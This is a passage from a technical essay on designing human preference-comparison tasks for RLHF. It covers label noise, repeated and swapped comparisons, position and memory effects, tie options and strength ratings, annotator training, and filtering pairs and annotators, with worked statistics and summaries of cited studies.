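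A simpler correction, robust DPO, uses one known error rate for every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. A single rate can't describe errors that are more common on close pairs. In the test with 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, robust DPO was right only 47.7% of the time.

Developers can also look for wrong labels and correct them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels improved it. Most of those labels were probably wrong already, which would explain why reversing them helped despite the damage that reversing close pairs can do. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on human labels, then reversed the labels that conflicted with the model's predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF. Language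 models trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. Pan and colleagues instead leave out labels that conflict with those on similar texts.

These methods use the majority of the labels to identify the wrong ones, which works for scattered errors but not for a bias that most annotators share. If hurried annotators usually favour the longer response, the reward model will learn to do the same and will flag the labels of a careful annotator who chose the shorter one.

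## Designing a comparison task that detects and reduces these effects

To measure a bias that most annotators share, a developer has to deliberately repeat or vary some comparisons during collection. The following plan does this with 20 annotators who make 100 comparisons each, for a total of 2,000.

### A plan for 2,000 comparisons

The annotators work in two rounds at least two weeks apart. In the first round, each annotator makes 55 comparisons. Thirty come from ten prompts with three responses each, and the annotator judges all three pairs. The other 25 are ordinary pairs that no other annotator sees in this round.

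In the second round, the annotator makes 45 comparisons. She judges one pair from each of her ten triples again exactly as before, and another pair from each triple with the two responses swapped. The other 25 are ordinary pairs that a colleague judged in the first round, half of them in swapped order.

| Part of the plan | Comparisons | What it measures | Example result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
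| Exact repeats | 200 | How often annotators repeat a choice | 68% agreement | 3.3 points |
| Swapped repeats | 200 | Strong position effects | No gap from exact repeats | 4.7 points |
| Completed triples | 600 (200 triples) | Cycles | 16% circular | 2.6 points |
| Ordinary pairs, two annotators each | 1,000 (500 pairs) | Agreement between annotators | 68% agreement | 2.1 points |

The standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the exact repeats, this is √(0.68 × 0.32/200), or 0.033. The 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors either way, from 61.5% to 74.5%. If every pair were equally hard, this interval would correspond to annotators making their usual choice 74% to 85% of the time.

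That calculation treats the 200 repeats as independent, but annotators differ. If their true retest agreement rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the estimated average for annotators in general rises to 3.9 points. For any one annotator, ten repeats give a standard error of 15 points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 5 points would take 87 repeats from that person.

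Comparing the ordinary pairs with the repeats shows whether annotators disagree because they are inconsistent or because they hold different but stable views. If they agree with themselves on 68% of the 400 repeats and with each other on 66% of the ordinary pairs, inconsistency explains most of the disagreement. If they agree with themselves on 85% of the repeats, stable differences explain most of it. The plan has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points between the two rates, provided that both sets of pairs are equally hard.

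The triples are less informative. Random error alone should produce cycles at most about half as often as reversals, so with a reversal rate of 32%, it could account for cycles in up to about 16% of triples. For the plan to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess, the true cycle rate would have to be about 24%, which is close to the 25% that random choice would produce. A developer who cares mainly about cycles should therefore repeat whole triples and fit the true-and-error model. Kendall's coefficient needs larger sets, such as eight responses to one prompt, which would take 28 comparisons.

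This plan covers 1,100 different pairs, whereas 2,000 single judgements would cover 2,000. That loss of coverage is reasonable for a pilot study, but a developer collecting 100,000 comparisons could use the same 400 repeats, and they would make up less than 1% of the total.

### Separating position effects from unreliability

A position effect makes exact repeats look more consistent, because the same habit favours the same response both times. It makes swapped repeats look less consistent, because the habit now favours the other response. If an annotator's two choices are independent and the order is random, the gap between the two kinds of repeat is

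exact agreement − swapped agreement = (P(A chosen when second) − P(A chosen when first))²

Plain unreliability lowers both kinds of agreement equally and leaves no gap. For two equally good responses, the position term *b* has these effects:

| Position term *b* | Agreement on exact repeats | Agreement on swapped repeats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.13 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.4 points |
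| 0.64 | 54.8% | 45.2% | 9.6 points |
| 1 | 60.7% | 39.3% | 21.4 points |

With a standard error of 4.7 points, the plan would not detect a *b* of 0.13, the estimate from HelpSteer2-Preference, and would barely detect the *b* of 0.64 found in some LLM judges.

Simply counting choices for the second response detects small effects better. The plan contains 1,600 first-time judgements in random order, so the share of these choices has a standard error of 1.25 percentage points. A *b* of 0.13 would raise that share by about three points. The count can also detect strong habits in individual annotators. An annotator with a *b* of 1 would choose the second response in about 70% of her 80 first-time judgements, with a standard error of 5.6 points.

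The swapped repeats are still worth having. For example, annotators might favour the first response when both are long and the second when both are short, and these opposite habits would cancel in a count but not in a squared difference.

Watts and colleagues repeated comparisons only with the positions swapped. Agreement between repeats was high, so any position effect was small, but if agreement had been 65%, they couldn't have told a position effect from carelessness.

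### Keeping memory out of the repeats

Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, cite a 1990 study in which about 70% of people correctly repeated an earlier answer after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. They conclude that two weeks may not be long enough for people to forget. In their own experiment, some people still remembered their answers after four months, but far fewer than within a single survey.

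Moving repeats further apart within one session may not help. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) found in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* that 60% of people reproduced an earlier answer after an average of 20 minutes, and estimated that 17% did so because of memory. Neither longer intervals within the survey nor a task designed to interfere with memory reduced this.

Pathologists who read the same slide twice may also remember their first reading. *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* left more than 14 days between readings, following professional guidelines, and rotated the images each time. According to *Validation of digital microscopy*, such gaps range from a few days to many months, and longer ones delay the study.

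A two-week gap is a sensible minimum for text, though nobody seems to have measured how long annotators remember comparisons of long responses. After several months they would remember less, but their standards could also change.

As in the survey method, the software can ask after each repeated choice whether the annotator remembers what she chose before. If those who say yes repeat their earlier choice much more often than those who say no, memory is probably inflating the measured consistency. The question has to come after the choice, or it will prompt the annotator to try to remember.

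Memory could also distort comparisons between strong and weak preferences. Several survey studies found that people remember extreme answers better, though others didn't. That could partly explain why the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who had a gap of only three days, repeated more of their "much better" choices.

### Order, source and number of responses

Randomizing the order takes almost no effort. Balancing it is slightly better because it guarantees that each model appears equally often in each position, as Watts and colleagues arranged.

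Some developers add a mirrored copy of each comparison to the training data, with the order of the responses reversed and the label changed to match. This stops a model that reads both responses from learning to favour a position. Mirroring doesn't correct the annotator's choice, so if the annotator chose a response because it came second, both copies contain the same mistake.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote each response is just as easy. Watts and colleagues did this but didn't measure its effect. Annotators may still be able to identify the model if a response names its developer or has a recognisable style.

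Showing two responses at a time keeps decoys off the screen and makes cycles detectable, but it requires more reading. Comparing four responses in all six pairs takes up to 12 readings, while ranking them in one list takes four.

The closest experiment on list formats, *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), doesn't settle the matter. Six trained annotators first picked the best of five summaries, then used a new interface to rank as many of the top summaries as they wanted. With the new interface, chance-corrected agreement on the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46, and the work took longer. But the annotators had used the old interface for six months, and agreement in the new one rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. Neither interface showed only two summaries.

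The same study found a relationship between how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting it and how well they agreed with one another. These changes are therefore a signal of difficulty, and software can record them in a pairwise task too, without asking another question.

### Ties, forced choice and strength ratings

Wang and colleagues left a tie option out of HelpSteer2-Preference so that annotators would have to choose a side and look for small differences. This is a good reason when small differences exist. With a tie option, an annotator who would otherwise choose A over B 60% of the time might always call the pair a tie, and the developer would not learn that she leans towards A.

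Forced choice does little harm when an annotator with no preference picks at random, since the errors average out to 50–50. It does more harm when she falls back on a habit, such as picking the longer response, because the reward model then learns the habit. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that adding a "don't know" option to surveys changes the distribution of answers dramatically. Many people evidently answer only because they have to.

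Forced choice doesn't get rid of ties. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs had an average preference that rounded to zero, for example when two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. We can't tell from the scores whether those three annotators had weak preferences or none.

Some annotators will use a tie option to avoid reading closely. Developers also often discard ties, even though a tie is evidence that two responses are close in quality. Counting a tie as half a win for each response keeps that information.

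A two-part question avoids most of these problems. The annotator first picks a side, then rates how strong her preference is, with "no real preference" as the lowest step. The developer gets a choice for every pair and can still find the pairs where that choice may mean nothing. The first part should make clear that a guess is acceptable.

Strength ratings can also improve a reward model, depending on how training uses them. Wang and colleagues coded strength as *m*, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and compared three penalties, where *g* is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one and σ is the logistic function:

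| Penalty | Formula | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | −log σ(g) | 91.5 |
| Strength as a required margin | −log σ(g − m) | 91.5 |
| Strength as a weight | −m log σ(g) | 92.7 |

Using strength as a weight makes a "much better" label count three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Using it as a margin pushes the scores apart by at least *m*, which assumes that the steps in the annotators' ratings match the model's scale. The 1.2-point gain is small, but a strength rating takes the annotator only one more click.

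### Stating criteria before the choice

Giving annotators explicit criteria might keep them from changing their standards between pairs. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) tested this kind of criteria on 200 pairs of responses to writing tasks. Three annotators judged one group of pairs directly. For the other group, they first scored the responses on expressiveness, readability, richness of content, logic and how well they followed the request, and then gave an overall preference. The annotators agreed more on the overall preference when they scored the criteria first.

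The two groups contained different pairs. If each group had about 100 pairs, an improvement of less than about nine points could be due to chance. The result also concerns agreement between annotators, so it doesn't show that individual annotators became more consistent. Giving five scores before every choice also adds a lot of work.

For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators read a list of features relevant to the prompt and picked the five they considered most important before choosing. This takes less time and lets annotators set their own priorities. They agreed on 70% of choices about helpfulness and 86% about harmlessness. There was no control group, so these figures don't show whether picking features first improved agreement, and 70% is within the 60% to 75% that Quan gives as typical.

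The order of scoring may matter too. If Tversky was right that judging each option as a whole makes cycles less likely, annotators should score one response on every criterion before moving to the other.

Annotators can interpret the same stated criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each can apply her own meaning consistently, so exact repeats would not reveal the difference. A developer would have to ask annotators what they understood by the word, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

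### More annotators for close pairs

When several annotators judge the same pair, the majority is more reliable than one person. If three annotators each make the same usual choice with probability *p*, the majority makes it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| One annotator | Majority of three | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 2 points |
| 71% | 80% | 9 points |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points |

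Extra annotators help most on moderately close pairs and hardly at all on near ties. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common of three labels tripled the labeling work but raised annotators' agreement with the researchers only modestly, from 72% to 77%.

Asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree takes fewer judgements than always asking all three, and gives the same verdict. If *p* is 80%, the first two disagree 32% of the time, so the average pair needs 2.32 judgements. About 160 of the 500 ordinary pairs in the plan would need a third judgement.

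Discussion raises agreement much more. The researchers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. They may have corrected each other's misreadings, or the more confident person may have prevailed. Having each person repeat the comparisons alone a few weeks later would help distinguish these explanations.

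### Teaching people to fit the model

Most of these measures are meant to remove influences on an annotator's choice. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead deliberately influence how people choose, so that the choices fit the model that will learn from them.

Their participants compared short paths in a grid game, not texts. A vehicle loses a point for most moves, gains a point for a coin, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned these values first, so the researchers knew what people were supposed to care about. They could then test two rules for choosing between paths:

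- Under the "score so far" rule, the better path is the one that has earned more points. Researchers call this partial return, and most earlier work on RLHF assumes it.
- Under the "best final score" rule, the better path is the one that can still lead to the higher total. In a game without chance, this is equivalent to a rule based on regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best possible play.

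Suppose one path collects two more coins than another but ends four moves further from the destination. Its score so far is two points higher, but the extra moves will subtract four points, so its best final score is two points lower.

In the first experiment, the interface displayed either the score so far or the regret for each path, but participants weren't told to use it. Each group had about 40 participants after filtering. Displaying this information isn't practical for real annotation, because it requires knowing the right values in advance.

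The second experiment taught participants to calculate one of the scores, gave them practice pairs with feedback and told them which considerations to ignore. The ten people in each group then judged 50 pairs each. In a follow-up, new participants learned the rule in the delivery game and applied it in a space game with different values.

The third experiment varied only the question between groups, with nine people in each. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

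The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule.

| Intervention | Rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Best final score | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Best final score | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Best final score | 72.9% | 72.6% |
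| New question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Best final score | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers and training them both worked in the original game. Training on the best final score didn't carry over to the new game, perhaps because it was tiring. Participants in that group found it harder to focus and were less confident that they could work out the score. The new question had a clear effect only for the score so far.

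In a final experiment, tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place, so a bad decision could have a lucky result. Rewording the question again did little to make people use the intended rule. One wording was meant to make people judge expected outcomes, but it shifted their choices significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions.

The evidence for training is weaker than the table suggests. The trained groups also saw a different question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the wording. The main statistical tests treat each comparison as independent, although only ten people supplied the roughly 500 comparisons in each group. Training also took time, and participants without it finished in about half as long.

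Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained reward functions on the choices and tested how often those functions led to near-perfect play. Influencing how people chose usually helped, but the group taught to judge by the score so far produced worse results than the control group when the learning method assumed people chose that way. The researchers attribute this to kinds of comparison missing from the data, and adding 50 artificial ones improved the results. So choices that fit a model of preferences better don't guarantee a better reward function.

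### Better measurement or a different judgement

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how people express their values, not the values themselves. This claim is plausible in the game, where everyone had learned the same point values. A participant who wants to reach the destination but miscalculates the distance answers more accurately after a lesson in counting moves.

After training, the researchers asked participants how often they agreed that the better path was always the one their rule favoured, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 in the group taught to use the best final score and 4.2 in the group taught to use the score so far. Both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time, so people in the second group often gave answers they only half agreed with.

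The control groups' results support this, since untrained people's choices matched the best final score more often than the best score so far. Training on the final score made people somewhat better at what they were already doing, whereas training on the score so far replaced their usual way of judging.

Most text has no comparable set of agreed values. Teaching annotators to check a citation helps them find errors they already care about, but teaching them that one factual error outweighs any gain in clarity tells them what to value. The second kind of teaching may make their choices more consistent and a better fit to the Bradley-Terry model, but the reward model will then learn the developer's policy. That can be legitimate as long as the developer doesn't present the result as what people prefer.

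Extra information can have this effect even without added instructions. In the first experiment, the displays moved people towards whichever rule the number supported. Showing annotators a fact-checking score will probably lead them to give more weight to accuracy, and showing a word count may lead them to give more weight to length.

To test whether training changes the standard annotators apply, a developer can leave a few annotators untrained and ask the trained ones how often they agree with the guidelines. If training mainly reduces mistakes, the two groups should usually favour the same responses, and the trained group should more often make the same choice when shown a pair again. If the two groups' majorities differ on many pairs, training has changed the standard.

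The particular rules in these experiments matter little for ordinary chatbot comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training treats a response as a single step, which removes most of the difference between the rules. They expect their approach to be more useful for longer tasks.

### Filtering pairs and annotators

Discarding disagreements always raises agreement among the labels that remain, so the higher agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference after filtering doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

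Removing hard pairs can hurt a reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that attempts to filter the data "generally hurt reward model accuracy". In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each from the same dataset. The four training sets contained pairs with the highest agreement, pairs with the lowest agreement, pairs with a range of agreement like that of the full dataset, and randomly chosen pairs.

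The model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 randomly chosen test comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The models also learned different things. The table shows how closely their scores tracked experts' ratings of news summaries, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
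|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Training only on easy pairs gave the best results for factual consistency but worse results for coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that models mostly learn superficial differences from easy comparisons. The results come from small training sets and one type of text, but they are evidence against assuming that the pairs with the most agreement are the best to keep.

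Filtering annotators is riskier when the developer has few repeats from each person. Suppose all 20 annotators in the plan have a true retest agreement of 68%. By chance, about four will give the same answer on five or fewer of their ten exact repeats. If the developer removes those four, measured agreement among the rest rises to about 73%, although nobody has become more reliable.

Annotators can also look careless when a comparison is difficult. An annotator who cares about both accuracy and readability may answer the same pair differently on a repeat when the two conflict, while one who always picks the longer response will answer consistently. A filter based on repeats would remove the first annotator and keep the second. Giving all annotators a similar mix of pairs makes it fairer to compare them, but it doesn't solve this problem.

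Pairs with an obvious answer are a better basis for excluding people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded anyone who preferred a path that ended in the worst outcome to one that didn't, or who failed a test on the rules. These checks removed 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. With so many people removed, those who remain may not be typical. In the training experiment, the checks removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned the best final score, so selection differed between the two groups.

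Strength ratings can help distinguish carelessness from difficulty. An annotator who reverses choices she marked "no real preference" has reported her uncertainty honestly. One who keeps reversing choices she marked "much better" is more likely to be careless, though even the chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* sometimes failed to repeat such choices. Instead of removing her right away, the developer can ask her to judge more repeats, or keep her labels and give them less weight with one of the training methods that allow for errors.
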